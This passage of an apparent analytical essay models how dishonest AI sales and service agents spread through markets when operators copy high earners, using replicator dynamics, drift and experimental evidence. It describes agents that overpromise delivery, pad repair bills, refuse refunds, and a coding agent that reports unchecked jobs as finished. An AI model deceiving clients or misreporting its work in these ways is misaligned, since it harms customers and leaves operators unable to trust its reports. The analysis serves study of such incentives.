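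At q = 0.4 or more, lying cannot enter the market by copying. Below that level, better detection reduces lying gradually, without a sudden collapse. The resting share of lying does not depend on the selection strength, β. If operators gave much less weight to earnings, say β = 0.1, lying would take about nine rounds to double at q = 0.1, but it would still end at 75%.

How long a round lasts depends on how often operators review their agents. Sixteen rounds would take four years at firms that review them every quarter, but about two weeks with an automated system that compares prompts every night.

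### Averages and single results

These figures are for operators who compare average earnings, but a liar's earnings vary from round to round. When 75% of agents lie, each liar earns 1.5 in the 90% of rounds when the client notices nothing and loses 3.5 in the rest, so it averages 1, the same as an honest agent. An operator who looks at a single round will usually see the liar earning more.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, worked out how people should copy when each sees only their own latest payoff and that of one other person, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. He looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the options pay. The best of these is to copy only someone who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. The more obvious rule of always copying someone who did better can lower a person's expected payoff.

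In the bidding market, an honest operator who copies anyone with a better result will copy nine out of ten liars it looks at, while a liar will switch to honesty only in the one round out of ten when the client catches it. Lying would therefore spread past 75% and eventually to everyone. Under Schlag's rule, the chance of copying also depends on the size of the difference. At the 75% mix, lying earns 0.5 more in nine comparisons out of ten, and honesty earns 4.5 more in the other one. Since 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.1 × 4.5, the two effects cancel and the share of liars stays at 75%.

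If everyone in a large population follows Schlag's rule, the share using each strategy changes according to the replicator equation. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) gives a short proof that this holds even when people compare single results. He also points out that it fails when the chance of copying is not proportional to the difference in payoffs, as in the pairwise comparison rule. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a catastrophic loss deters copiers hardly more than a bad one does. If operators used that rule with β = 1 on single rounds, the share of liars would settle at about 89% instead of 75%. Liars would then earn 0.72 on average and honest agents 1, but copying would still not reduce the share of liars.

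A rare, heavy penalty may therefore deter copiers less than a frequent, light one with the same average loss. The rest of this section uses average earnings again, so only the product qL matters.

### Losses that everyone shares

So far, lying has not reduced honest agents' payoffs. But in practice, clients who have had several late deliveries may pay less for any agent's promise, or stop using agents to find suppliers. Suppose this loss of trust subtracts 0.8x from every agent's payoff, honest or not.

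The market still settles at 75%. The loss at that point is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so liars and honest agents alike earn 0.4, compared with 1 in a fully honest market. The honest agents bear this loss even though they did nothing to cause it.

Copying does not correct this because it responds only to the difference between what honest and dishonest agents earn. The loss of 0.8x lowers both payoffs equally, so it does not change that difference. An operator that compares this year's income with that of an earlier, honest year will notice the fall from 1 to 0.4, but it will find no better strategy to copy because its honest and dishonest rivals all earn 0.4 too.

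A single firm also has little reason to become honest on its own. If one firm in a market of 100 did so, the dishonest share would fall by one percentage point, and the trust this restored would be worth 0.008 to every firm. The total benefit would be 0.8, of which the reformed firm would get a hundredth. A company running a large part of the market's agents would get more of the benefit, so it would have a better reason to make its agents honest.

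This is consistent with Schlag, whose rule never lowers expected payoffs in a model where each option pays the same however many people choose it, as when farmers choose between two types of seed. When one person's choice changes what others earn, as it does here, a rule that is sensible for each copier can leave all of them poorer.

Some copying rules respond to the general level of earnings. In the Moran process, from population genetics, an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its earnings. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that change under this rule is fast in populations that do badly and slow in those that do well. An advantage of 0.1 speeds up change more when average earnings are 0.4 than when they are 1. The direction of change still depends on which strategy earns more, so a general fall in earnings does not favour honesty.

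### When lying pays, and when it stops paying

The bidding market settles at a mixture because its liars reduce each other's earnings. Other markets work differently. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify two-strategy games by whether a strategy earns more than its rival when it is rare and when it is common. For lying, this means checking the sign of Δ when almost everyone is honest (x near 0) and when almost everyone lies (x near 1).

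If Δ is positive at every mix, including both ends, lying always earns more than honesty. This could happen where each customer deals with only one agent and has nothing to compare it with. Suppose repair firms use agents to diagnose faults and quote for the work. An agent gains about as much from adding an unnecessary part to the bill whether or not other firms' agents do it too. If padding the bill gains 1 and the expected penalty is 0.5, an agent that pads earns 0.5 more than an honest one at every mix, and copying spreads the practice to every firm. With the same loss of trust as before, each firm then earns 0.7, compared with 1 if they had all stayed honest. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, cheating) whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone defects.

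If Δ is positive when lying is rare and negative when it is common, copying leads to a stable mixture. In the bidding market, this happens whenever g > qL > 0. A one-off clean-up does not last in such a market. If a platform replaced all but one of the overpromising agents with honest ones, lying would return to 75% unless the payoffs had changed.

The third possibility is that Δ is negative when lying is rare and positive when it is common, so each behaviour earns more where most agents already follow it. This could happen if clients check only the bids that look unusual. Clients question a six-week promise when most bidders say ten weeks, but once most say six, nobody questions it and an honest bid of ten weeks loses the contract. Suppose a false promise always gains 1, the penalty is 5, and the chance of detection is 0.5(1 − x), which falls as lying becomes more common. Then Δ = 1 − 2.5(1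 − x), which is zero at x = 60%. Lying dies out if its share starts below 60% and takes over if it starts above.

A few dishonest newcomers do no lasting harm to an honest market of this kind. But if a popular software update made 70% of agents overpromise, the habit would keep spreading after the vendor withdrew the update, because honest agents would now earn less than dishonest ones. A temporary clean-up can also have a permanent effect if it brings the share of agents that overpromise below 60%.

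Honest agents can also earn more than liars at every mix of the two, as they do in the bidding market when q is above 0.4. Copying then removes lying wherever it appears. The copying rule is the same in all of these markets, so the different outcomes come from the payoffs. Which pattern a real market follows is an open question. Ying and colleagues' arena has only two bidders at a time, so it can show that a false promise wins, but not how the advantage changes as lying spreads through a market.

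### Whether people copy like this

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tested the copying rule on 400 students playing a prisoner's dilemma for money. Groups of 16 played 25 rounds. In each round, every student made one choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied to games with four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the students saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

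The analysis covered 5,760 decisions from the 15 groups in which neighbours stayed the same. Students were more likely to switch the further ahead their best neighbour using the other strategy was, much as the pairwise comparison rule predicts. The best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25, which indicates that the students neither ignored earnings nor always copied the top earner. The estimate depends on the stakes of this game, so it is a poor guide to β in a market for sales agents.

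One weakness of the fit is that the pairwise comparison rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, although defectors were less willing to change. Where both strategies earned the same, the fitted curves have about 53% of cooperators switching but only 31% of defectors. If operators were similarly reluctant to give up a dishonest prompt, lying would settle at a higher share than the model predicts.

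Students also often switched without any example to follow. Among those whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, 28% of cooperators (from only 45 cases) and 25% of defectors changed anyway. If a quarter of agents in the bidding market changed strategy at random each round and the rest used the pairwise comparison rule, about 37% would lie even at q = 0.4, where copying alone prevents lying from spreading. At q = 0.1, random switching would instead reduce lying from 75% to about 57%. Operators probably change their agents less casually than the students changed their choices, and the students' choices also became more predictable: copying the best neighbour failed to explain 38% of them at the start and, on the fitted curve, about 15% by the last round.

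A later analysis of the same experiment casts doubt on how much of this was copying. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found that about 75% of choices matched the best-earning neighbour's previous choice. But that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. When the researchers kept each student's choices but shuffled the neighbours, so that real copying was impossible, the share of matches fell only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant.

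The students' choices also depended on their own last move. When many neighbours had cooperated, students who had cooperated were more likely to do so again, while those who had defected were less likely to cooperate. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways players might adjust this behaviour. Only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all the experimental results. People do respond to earnings, but in this game they may have learned more from their own than from their neighbours'.

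The students had an easier problem than most operators do, because they had two options and could work out for themselves what each would pay. An operator choosing among thousands of prompts has more reason to look at what works for others. There is even less evidence about language-model agents, although the agents in the search game described earlier copied often, with little regard for who was earning more.

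### Agents that work out their own payoffs

A capable agent might not need to copy others, because it could read the market's rules, estimate the penalty and decide for itself whether to overstate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) makes a similar objection to imitation models of human society, because people do more than imitate, especially when their interests conflict. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates both kinds of agent. Its simple rule-based agents copy the settings of high earners, while its language-model agents read about past outcomes, propose norms in plain language and vote on them. The language-model agents' behavior depends partly on the model's own tendencies and on the wording of the prompt.

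In the bidding market, however, reasoning produces the same share of liars as copying. An agent that calculates correctly finds that lying pays better when fewer than 75% of its rivals lie, and that honesty pays better above that share. If agents revise their choices a few at a time, the share of liars again settles at 75%. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Szabó and Fáth write in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that the stable resting points of a very wide range of learning and copying rules are Nash equilibria. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) compares agents that choose the best reply to their neighbours with agents that copy by a proportional rule. In a very large population, the copiers also reach Nash equilibria, though by a different path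 and with far less reasoning.

Reasoning can even make matters worse than copying does. When every agent in a market is honest, copiers have no liar to copy, so the market stays honest until someone invents the tactic. An agent that works out its own payoffs can see that the first liar would earn 1.5 more, and start lying without an example. Traulsen and Hauert similarly distinguish rules that only redistribute existing strategies from rules that can introduce new ones.

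The objection is stronger when a liar bears a noticeable part of the damage it does. Imagine a marketplace of four firms in which each liar gains 1 for itself and costs every firm, including itself, 1.5 in lost trust. Lying leaves the liar 0.5 worse off than honesty would, but still 1 ahead of its honest rivals. Firms that copy higher earners would start lying, while a firm that calculated its own payoff would not. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. Players who copy others based on payoffs can cooperate only up to a certain rate, but players who judge a change by what they would earn from it can exceed that limit. In a large market the difference mostly disappears, because each firm's own lies hardly affect the trust it enjoys.

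Foster and colleagues are particularly interested in players who differ from each other, as bidding firms do. A firm that can deliver in six weeks may win contracts with a prompt that truthfully promises this. If a slower rival installs the same prompt, the promise becomes false, although nobody wrote a lie. An operator who asked whether the strategy suited its own firm might notice the problem before making a late delivery.

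Operators often lack the information to reason this carefully. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who tell each other which model they run, what general attitude they gave it and roughly how satisfied they are. They do not share the strategy their agent follows, because users typically cannot see it. Copying a satisfied user's settings may then be the best an operator can do, however clever its agent is.

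An agent's own reasoning also doesn't determine which agents remain in use. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by a constant. In a model of imitation, this has the same effect as raising β, and defection became more common. The language models, taken together, cooperated more as the stakes rose. The paper warns against treating this difference as a test of the imitation model, because that model describes selection among strategies, while the language model results describe how fixed models play. Both effects can occur in the same market. A model may become more honest when more money is at stake, and its operator may then replace it if a less honest rival is earning more.

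## Copying from scores that hide the costs

So far we have assumed that operators compare what agents actually earn, but many see only a sales dashboard, a leaderboard or a rival's good month. If what they see leaves out part of the cost of dishonesty, copying can spread a dishonest strategy even when it earns less than an honest one.

### Penalties that arrive late or on another account

Suppose operators in the bidding market see only a fraction s of the penalty for a false promise. They act as if the payoff difference were g(1 − x) − sqL, and the share of liars settles at 1 − sqL/g. With s = 0.2 and the earlier values (g = 2, q = 0.1, L = 5), liars make up 95% of agents, compared with 75% when operators see the whole penalty. At that point a liar actually earns 0.6 per round and an honest agent earns 1, but their visible earnings are equal.

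Better detection also helps less when operators see only part of the penalty. To keep lying out of the market, the chance of detection must reach g/(sL). That threshold is 0.4 when operators see the whole penalty, but it rises to 2, which is impossible for a probability, when they see only a fifth of it (s = 0.2). Even if clients caught every false promise, half the agents would go on lying and lose 3 per round. Real firms with such losses would soon run out of money or check their own accounts.

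An operator's own accounts correct some of the error, because operators usually know their own refunds better than their rivals'. Suppose every operator counts its own penalties in full and sees a fifth of everyone else's. Under the pairwise comparison rule, this has the same effect as every operator seeing 60% of all penalties. Lying then settles at 85%, and a detection rate of two thirds is enough to prevent it from spreading.

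A delay hides penalties mainly while lying is spreading. If refunds come four rounds after the false promise, the first liars seem to earn 2 more than their honest rivals, and with β = 1 their number grows about 21-fold in those four rounds. By then, at most one liar in twenty has been lying long enough to pay a refund, so nearly all of them look successful. Once growth slows, a larger share of liars are paying refunds, and the share of agents that lie should fall back towards 75%. But this fall depends on the record linking each refund to the prompt that caused it. Otherwise, an operator that has since switched to an honest prompt may blame that prompt for the old one's refunds.

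Some costs are missing from an agent's score because someone else bears them. If a firm's support department pays the refunds, the sales agent's score stays high while the firm loses money. The firm can fix this by combining the sales and support figures. If the customer bears the loss, as when the simulated vending agents refused refunds, better accounting won't help, because the firm's books already show correctly that cheating made money.

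### Failures that drop out of view

In a simpler hypothetical market, payoffs don't depend on how many agents lie. An honest agent always earns 1 per round. A dishonest agent earns 3 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.4. Lying therefore earns less than honesty on average, even though it earns more in most rounds.

Suppose 500 agents are honest and 500 are dishonest. In a typical round, 400 of the liars earn 3 and 100 lose 10. If operators shut down those 100 agents and the marketplace deletes their pages, a newcomer will find 400 liars who earned 3 and 500 honest agents who earned 1. Lying will seem to earn 2 more than honesty, when on average it earns 0.6 less.

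Denrell (2003) made this argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers learn from surviving firms because those are the ones they can observe, and books and the business press focus on the most successful survivors. A risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if the two are unrelated across all firms, and careful, well-informed practices can look worse.

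The idea came to Denrell at a seminar, as Krakovsky (2004) recounts in an article for Stanford's business school. The speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting after early failures and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a persuasive person with a bad idea can lose a lot of other people's money.

Failures can also disappear when the firm survives but changes its approach. This is probably common with agents, because an operator can quickly overwrite a prompt that lost a client, and other operators never learn that the prompt failed. Better records would solve only part of the problem. Denrell points out that people tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, even when they know as much about the failure as about the success.

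However, shutting down failed liars also reduces lying directly, so the outcome depends on how fast operators copy. In the example, a fifth of the liars are shut down each round. Suppose that honest agents replace them and that every operator makes one comparison per round with β = 1. While lying is rare, copying then increases the number of surviving liars by about 76% per round, more than replacing those shut down. If operators compare less often than about once every three rounds, liars are shut down faster than others copy them, and lying dies out.

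### Copying the top performer

Now suppose that every result stays visible but operators copy only the agent that earned the most. If two of 20 agents are dishonest, an honest agent comes top only when both dishonest agents lose in the same round, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The leader is dishonest in the other 96% of rounds. Once copying has produced two more dishonest agents, an honest agent leads in only one round out of 625.

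Ranking agents by their average score over many rounds helps less than one might expect. Over ten rounds, a liar stays ahead of the honest agents if it loses no more than once, and over fifty rounds if it loses no more than seven times. The table gives the liar's chances of staying ahead.

| Rounds in the record | A given liar is ahead of an honest agent | A liar leads 20 agents (2 dishonest) | A liar leads 100 agents (10 dishonest) |
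|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 61% | 99% |
| 50 | 19% | 34% | 88% |

With fifty rounds of data, an operator that compares one liar with one honest agent will find the honest agent ahead 81% of the time. An operator that looks at the top of a 100-agent leaderboard will still usually find a liar there, because a larger market has more liars and any one of them can reach the top by luck.

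Copying the top earner can spread lying because lying is a gamble with a higher best outcome than honesty. If a lie always brought a small loss, a liar would never be the top earner. If honest agents' earnings varied more, perhaps because they won fewer but larger contracts, copying the top earner could spread honesty instead.

### Large losses and the copying rule

As in the bidding market, copying a randomly chosen peer can spread lying if operators look at single results. Under the pairwise comparison rule with β = 1 and the payoffs used here, an honest agent copies a dishonest one with probability 0.70, while the reverse happens with probability 0.30. Lying therefore spreads until every agent does it, and each earns 0.4 on average instead of the 1 it could have earned.

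A bigger loss would not change this, because a liar that has just lost 10 is already almost certain to switch. If the loss were 1,000, the two probabilities would still be 0.70 and 0.30, even though a liar would lose nearly 200 per round on average.

Schlag's proportional rule favors the strategy with the higher average payoff, which here is honesty. Under this rule, an agent copies a better earner with a probability equal to the gap between their payoffs divided by 11, the largest possible gap between an honest and a dishonest agent. An honest agent then copies a dishonest one with probability 0.8 × 2/11, or 0.145, while a dishonest agent copies an honest one with probability 0.2 × 11/11, or 0.2, so lying declines. This happens because, as Fontanari proves, adding up the proportional gaps over all pairs of agents leaves only the difference between the two average payoffs.

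The proportional rule is slow, however. Once liars are rare, their number takes about 13 rounds to halve. The operator must also know the largest possible gap in advance. If the operator has never seen a big loss and divides by 2, an honest agent will copy every winning liar it meets, and lying will spread again.

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) found that the details of a copying rule can matter even when everyone compares average payoffs. They compared rules based on imitation with rules in which successful individuals reproduce more. The two kinds of rule can give a newcomer different chances of taking over the population when payoffs depend on who else is present and strongly influence who is copied or reproduces. A prediction about a real market therefore needs evidence of how people choose whom to copy.

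### Experiments with lucky winners

*When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (Van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019) gave people six choices between a certain $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing. The gamble pays only $1 on average. Before choosing, each of 96 participants saw the record of someone who had supposedly done the task before. The best and worst performers had both gambled five times, but the best earned $11.10 and the worst earned $1.10.

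Participants who saw the best performer gambled 2.56 times on average, compared with 1.33 times for those who saw the worst. Both groups had read about the same strategy and knew the odds, so the difference came from the luck of the person they saw. The third group, who saw an average performer who had gambled twice, gambled 1.59 times.

In a second experiment, participants could choose whose record to see. 33% picked the best performer, 56% the average one and 11% the worst. Those who looked at the best performer then gambled 3.22 times, compared with 1.89 times for people who saw nobody's record. People who like gambling may also be more likely to look at the best performer, which could explain some of this difference. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the records at random.

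In *Imitation and Luck* (2007), Offerman and Schotter let people look up earlier participants, ranked by success, before making a risky decision whose result depended partly on luck. Participants could have used the records to work out a good decision, but most looked up and copied people who had taken large risks and been lucky. The published version, *Imitation and luck* (2009), reports that a simple rule of imitating the best described behaviour well, although it was not optimal in any of the tasks.

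The second experiment used a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its true value. People tend to bid too much in one version of the game and too little in the other. Copying successful bidders pushed people towards risk in both versions, which made the overbidding worse but reduced the underbidding.

The closest parallel to choosing an agent from a leaderboard is an experiment on copy trading, where an investor's account automatically repeats another person's trades. In *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018), students at Heidelberg chose one of four assets, ranging from a safe one to one that could rise fast or crash. For a second round of investing, 48 students saw a list of 80 earlier participants, ranked by profit and displayed five at a time. They could choose an asset themselves or click to copy someone.

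Seventeen students copied someone. Twelve of them chose the top earner, and fifteen chose someone who had held the riskiest asset. In the group that could copy, 65% chose that asset or copied someone who had, compared with 32% in a group that saw no list. In a group that saw the list but couldn't copy, 48% chose the asset, so the ranking alone seems to have made people take more risk. The screen layout may have contributed, because 29% of the students who could copy never looked beyond the top five and so never saw the riskiest asset do badly.

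Students who had chosen more cautiously between lotteries earlier were more likely to copy. This suggests that an operator that distrusts its own judgement and picks the market leader's prompt for safety could end up with the riskiest strategy available. However, the group that could copy earned the most on average of the three, mainly because the top earner, whom most copiers followed, switched to a moderate asset in the second round and did well with it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how copying affects earnings, though it is good evidence about what people copy.

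Copying on real trading platforms is also highly concentrated. Apesteguia and colleagues collected public data from four of them in 2018. The most-copied 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% to 93% of all copying relationships, depending on the platform. If operators choose agents in a similar way, the luck of a few leading agents could determine which agents most of the market uses.

None of these participants could gain by deceiving anyone, so the experiments apply to dishonesty only where it resembles a gamble, with frequent gains and an occasional heavy loss. Some operators may also refuse to copy a winner if they can see that its method is dishonest, which would slow the spread.

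### Careless methods in simulated laboratories

Copying from a misleading score can increase false claims even if nobody means to deceive. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated this in a population of 100 research laboratories. Each lab tests hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. A lab gains prestige from its publications, which helps it pass on its methods.

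A lab's methods have two main features. Power, W, is the chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and effort, e, is the care the lab takes to avoid false results, on a scale from 1 to 100. The chance that a lab wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

W/(1 + (1 − W)e).

More effort reduces this chance but takes time, so a lab with effort e starts a new study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e).

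The labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. By these formulas, such a lab publishes about 0.08 new findings per step, and 36% of them are false. A lab with the same power and the minimum effort of 1 publishes 0.68 per step, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

After each step, one of the older labs closes. The program then samples ten labs at random, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new lab with the same methods, apart from occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each set of conditions, with a million steps per run. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell and false findings multiplied. Careless labs publish more and so have more successors, even though no lab in the model intends to cheat or changes its methods to win. Smaldino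 and McElreath add that the decline would be faster if labs also deliberately copied successful ones.

A coding agent that reports jobs as finished without checking them will record more completed jobs than a careful one, but more of its reports will be false. If operators copy the agents with the most completed jobs, checking could gradually disappear, and a dishonest strategy would spread even if nobody told the agents to lie.

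The decline in that first version of the model is not very surprising, because careless labs earn more on average and face no penalty. Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which labs repeat published studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort fell more slowly, but it still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications.

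To find out why, they compared careful labs (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler model without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs earned more on average. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these included the highest earners. The main model picks the highest earner of ten labs to reproduce, so it selects these lucky ones, just as a leaderboard of bidding agents favours those that lied and weren't caught.

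*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) checked the result by rebuilding the model from its written description. Kohrt did this without help from Smaldino and McElreath, who joined later to discuss the results. The new version revealed a coding error in the original. A lab's tendency to replicate could change over time, but the program always used the starting value of 1%, so this tendency never affected the lab's success.

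With the error fixed, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because labs could easily publish careless replications. It fell again once effort was so low that careless new findings brought greater rewards. Effort declined throughout, so the main conclusion held. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a formal correction. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) had also reproduced the original decline.

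These checks show that the program does what its designers say, but not that real science works this way. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that they did not test the full range of parameter values. They also note that committees judge scientists on more than the number of their papers, which may be enough to keep standards high in some fields. Picking the best of ten may exaggerate the effect of luck, though Kohrt and colleagues report similar results from a later version in which labs reproduced in proportion to their payoffs.

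Stewart and Plotkin (2020) object in *The natural selection of good science* that labs in the original model cannot choose their hypotheses well. In their own model, a lab can work on theory, which takes effort but helps it pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. High effort then evolves again, and false positives fall to a technical minimum even without replication.

Smaldino and McElreath's formulas show part of the reason. The least careful lab publishes nearly nine times as many findings as a careful one when a tenth of the hypotheses are true, but under three times as many when half are true. A bidding agent could get a similar effect by first checking which contracts its firm can deliver on time and bidding only for those. It would have less to gain from overpromising, but it would have to spend resources on the checking, and a rival that bid for everything might still have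 more wins on the leaderboard.

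## Chance in small groups of agents

In the examples so far, luck affected what agents earned, but it also affects who copies whom. In a small group, luck in copying can by itself spread a dishonest strategy to every agent, even if the strategy earns slightly less than honesty and every operator can see the full payoffs.

### How drift works

Suppose ten firms each run one bidding agent. One agent is dishonest and overstates, the other nine are honest and accurate, and all ten earn the same. Under the pairwise comparison rule, an agent copies a peer with equal earnings half the time. Nothing changes when two agents with the same strategy meet. When an honest and a dishonest agent meet, each is equally likely to be the one deciding whether to copy, so the number of dishonest agents is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one.

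Half the time, the first change in the number of dishonest agents is from one to zero, and the strategy disappears. Otherwise the number rises to two, and the next change makes it one or three. It keeps rising or falling by one until it reaches zero or ten. Then it stops, because copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. If it stops at ten, all the agents use the dishonest strategy, which has then reached fixation.

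The chance that all ten agents end up dishonest is one in ten. The number of dishonest agents is equally likely to rise or fall, so its average across many such groups stays at one. Every group ends with either none or ten, so a tenth of the groups must end with ten to keep that average. In a group of N agents, the chance is 1/N.

Drift is slower in larger groups. When drift spreads one agent's strategy to a whole group of N agents, it takes 2(N − 1) rounds on average, with one comparison per agent per round, according to Traulsen and Hauert's formula for fixation times. That is 18 rounds for ten agents and 198 for a hundred.

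*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) illustrates the effect of size with simulated populations of 10 to 10,000 in which half the members start with a given variant. In the smallest populations, the variant soon takes over or disappears. Its share changes more slowly in larger ones, but with enough time and no other influence, it eventually takes over or disappears there too.

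### The chance that one agent's strategy takes over

Now let the dishonest payoff differ from the honest one by a constant amount Δ, as in the repair market, where padding the bill pays the same however many firms do it. When the number of dishonest agents changes, a fall is exp(−βΔ) times as likely as a rise. Call this ratio γ, and let φⱼ be the chance that dishonesty takes over when j agents are dishonest. The chance from j is a weighted average of the chances from j + 1 and j − 1, which gives

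φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γ(φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁).

Each additional dishonest agent therefore raises the chance by γ times as much as the one before. The chance is 0 with no dishonest agents and 1 with N of them, so the increases add up to 1:

φ₁(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = 1.

Summing the series gives the fixation probability of a single agent's strategy:

φ₁ = (1 − exp(−βΔ))/(1 − exp(−NβΔ)).

When Δ = 0, all N terms in the series equal 1, and the chance is 1/N as before. Traulsen and Hauert note that the same formula describes a gene whose carriers have a fixed reproductive advantage of exp(βΔ), so the result isn't specific to this copying rule.

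When a dishonest tactic slightly lowers earnings (βΔ = −0.1), an honest agent that compares itself with a dishonest one copies it 47.5% of the time, and a dishonest agent that compares itself with an honest one copies it 52.5% of the time. The next table compares this tactic with one that doesn't affect earnings and one that slightly raises them.

| Group size | Costly (βΔ = −0.1) | No difference | Profitable (βΔ = +0.1) |
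|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1% | 10% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1% | 9.5% |

The disadvantageous tactic takes over a group of ten about once in 16 attempts, but a group of a hundred only about 5 times in a million. Its disadvantage in each comparison is the same in both groups, but it has to survive many more comparisons to take over the larger one.

The spread of dishonesty therefore depends heavily on how a market divides into groups. If 10,000 agents are split into 1,000 separate groups of ten, perhaps because each firm's agents copy only each other, and each group starts with one dishonest agent, about 61 groups will end up wholly dishonest. If all 10,000 agents copied each other instead, the same 1,000 dishonest agents would have practically no chance of taking over.

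A tactic that made no difference to earnings would have taken over about 100 of the 1,000 groups, so the 61 takeovers suggest that dishonesty lowers earnings. Someone who investigated only those 61 groups might conclude the opposite, since dishonesty replaced honesty in every one of them. With 50 groups instead of 1,000, the expected numbers would be three takeovers for dishonesty and five for a tactic with no effect, which are too close to tell apart.

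Chance also eliminates most new tactics that are profitable. A slightly profitable one disappears about 90% of the time even in a very large group, usually while only a few agents use it. In the bidding market, where a lone liar earned 1.5 more than its rivals, lying would still die out about 22% of the time with β = 1. The earlier calculation avoided this problem by starting with 1% of a large market already lying.

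Wu and colleagues give a rule of thumb that chance dominates when βN is much smaller than 1 and payoffs dominate when it is much larger. This assumes payoff differences of around 1. For a constant difference Δ, the number to compare with 1 is N|βΔ|, which is 1 for the costly tactic in a group of ten and 10 in a group of a hundred.

### What a small group does in the long run

A group that has become wholly honest or wholly dishonest stays that way until an agent tries a new strategy. If new strategies are rare enough, each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives, so the group is nearly always uniform. It then switches between the two states at rates set by the fixation probabilities. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, use this method to calculate how much time a population spends with each of six strategies, some of which include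 simulated guilt after cheating.

In a group of ten with βΔ = −0.1, a dishonest newcomer takes over an honest group 6.1% of the time, and an honest newcomer takes over a dishonest group 15.1% of the time. If both kinds of newcomer are equally common, the group is dishonest about 29% of the time (6.1/(6.1 + 15.1)). A group of a hundred would be dishonest about 0.005% of the time.

The result depends on how often new tactics are dishonest. If dishonest new tactics were four times as common as honest ones, the group of ten would be dishonest 62% of the time, even though dishonesty still earned less. A model that tends to make prompts more boastful when it rewrites them could have this effect.

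Lying can also spread further in a small group than in a large market. With a detection rate of 0.1, the large bidding market settled at 75% liars. In a group of ten with the same payoffs and β = 1, a single liar's strategy has a 68% chance of taking over completely, which takes about 21 rounds on average when it happens. The group passes through the 75% mixture, but a short run of luck is enough to turn the last two or three honest agents into liars. With a hundred agents, a complete takeover takes more than 2,000 rounds on average, so the mixture would look permanent.

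When the whole group is dishonest, an honest newcomer earns more than the liars around it, but its honesty has less than a 1% chance of spreading to the whole group, because honesty loses its advantage once a quarter of the agents are honest. If new tactics are rare, and lying appears in honest groups as often as honesty appears in dishonest ones, the group of ten is entirely dishonest about 99% of the time. At a detection rate of 0.3, the large market settles at 25% liars, while the group of ten is entirely honest about 99% of the time. Better detection can therefore reduce lying more in small groups than the large-market figures suggest.

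### Crossing a tipping point by luck

Some markets have a tipping point because lying and honesty each earn more where they are already common. In the earlier market where clients check only unusual bids, lying earned more than honesty once over 60% of agents were liars. A small group can pass the tipping point by chance. With β = 1 and ten agents, a single liar's strategy has a 0.5% chance of spreading to the whole group, compared with 10% if lying and honesty earned the same. With a hundred agents, the chance is too small to matter.

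When selection is weak, the one-third rule shows whether payoffs help or hinder a newcomer in such a market. The newcomer's chance of taking over is greater than 1/N if its tipping point is below one third, and smaller if it is above. In the example, the tipping point for lying is 60%, so payoffs work against a lone liar. They also work against a lone honest agent in a dishonest market, because honesty would have to reach 40% before it earned more. With β = 0.001 and a hundred agents, the liar's chance is about 0.97% and the honest agent's about 0.99%, compared with 1% for a strategy that makes no difference to payoffs. Payoffs therefore slightly protect whichever behaviour is already established.

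The figure of one third comes from averaging over every step in the spread of the newcomer's strategy, from one agent to all N. Early steps count for more because every successful takeover passes through them and most attempts fail there. The weight falls steadily from the first step to the last, so the weighted average position is a third of the way along. The newcomer's strategy therefore meets the rule if it would earn more than the existing one in a group where a third of the agents already used it.

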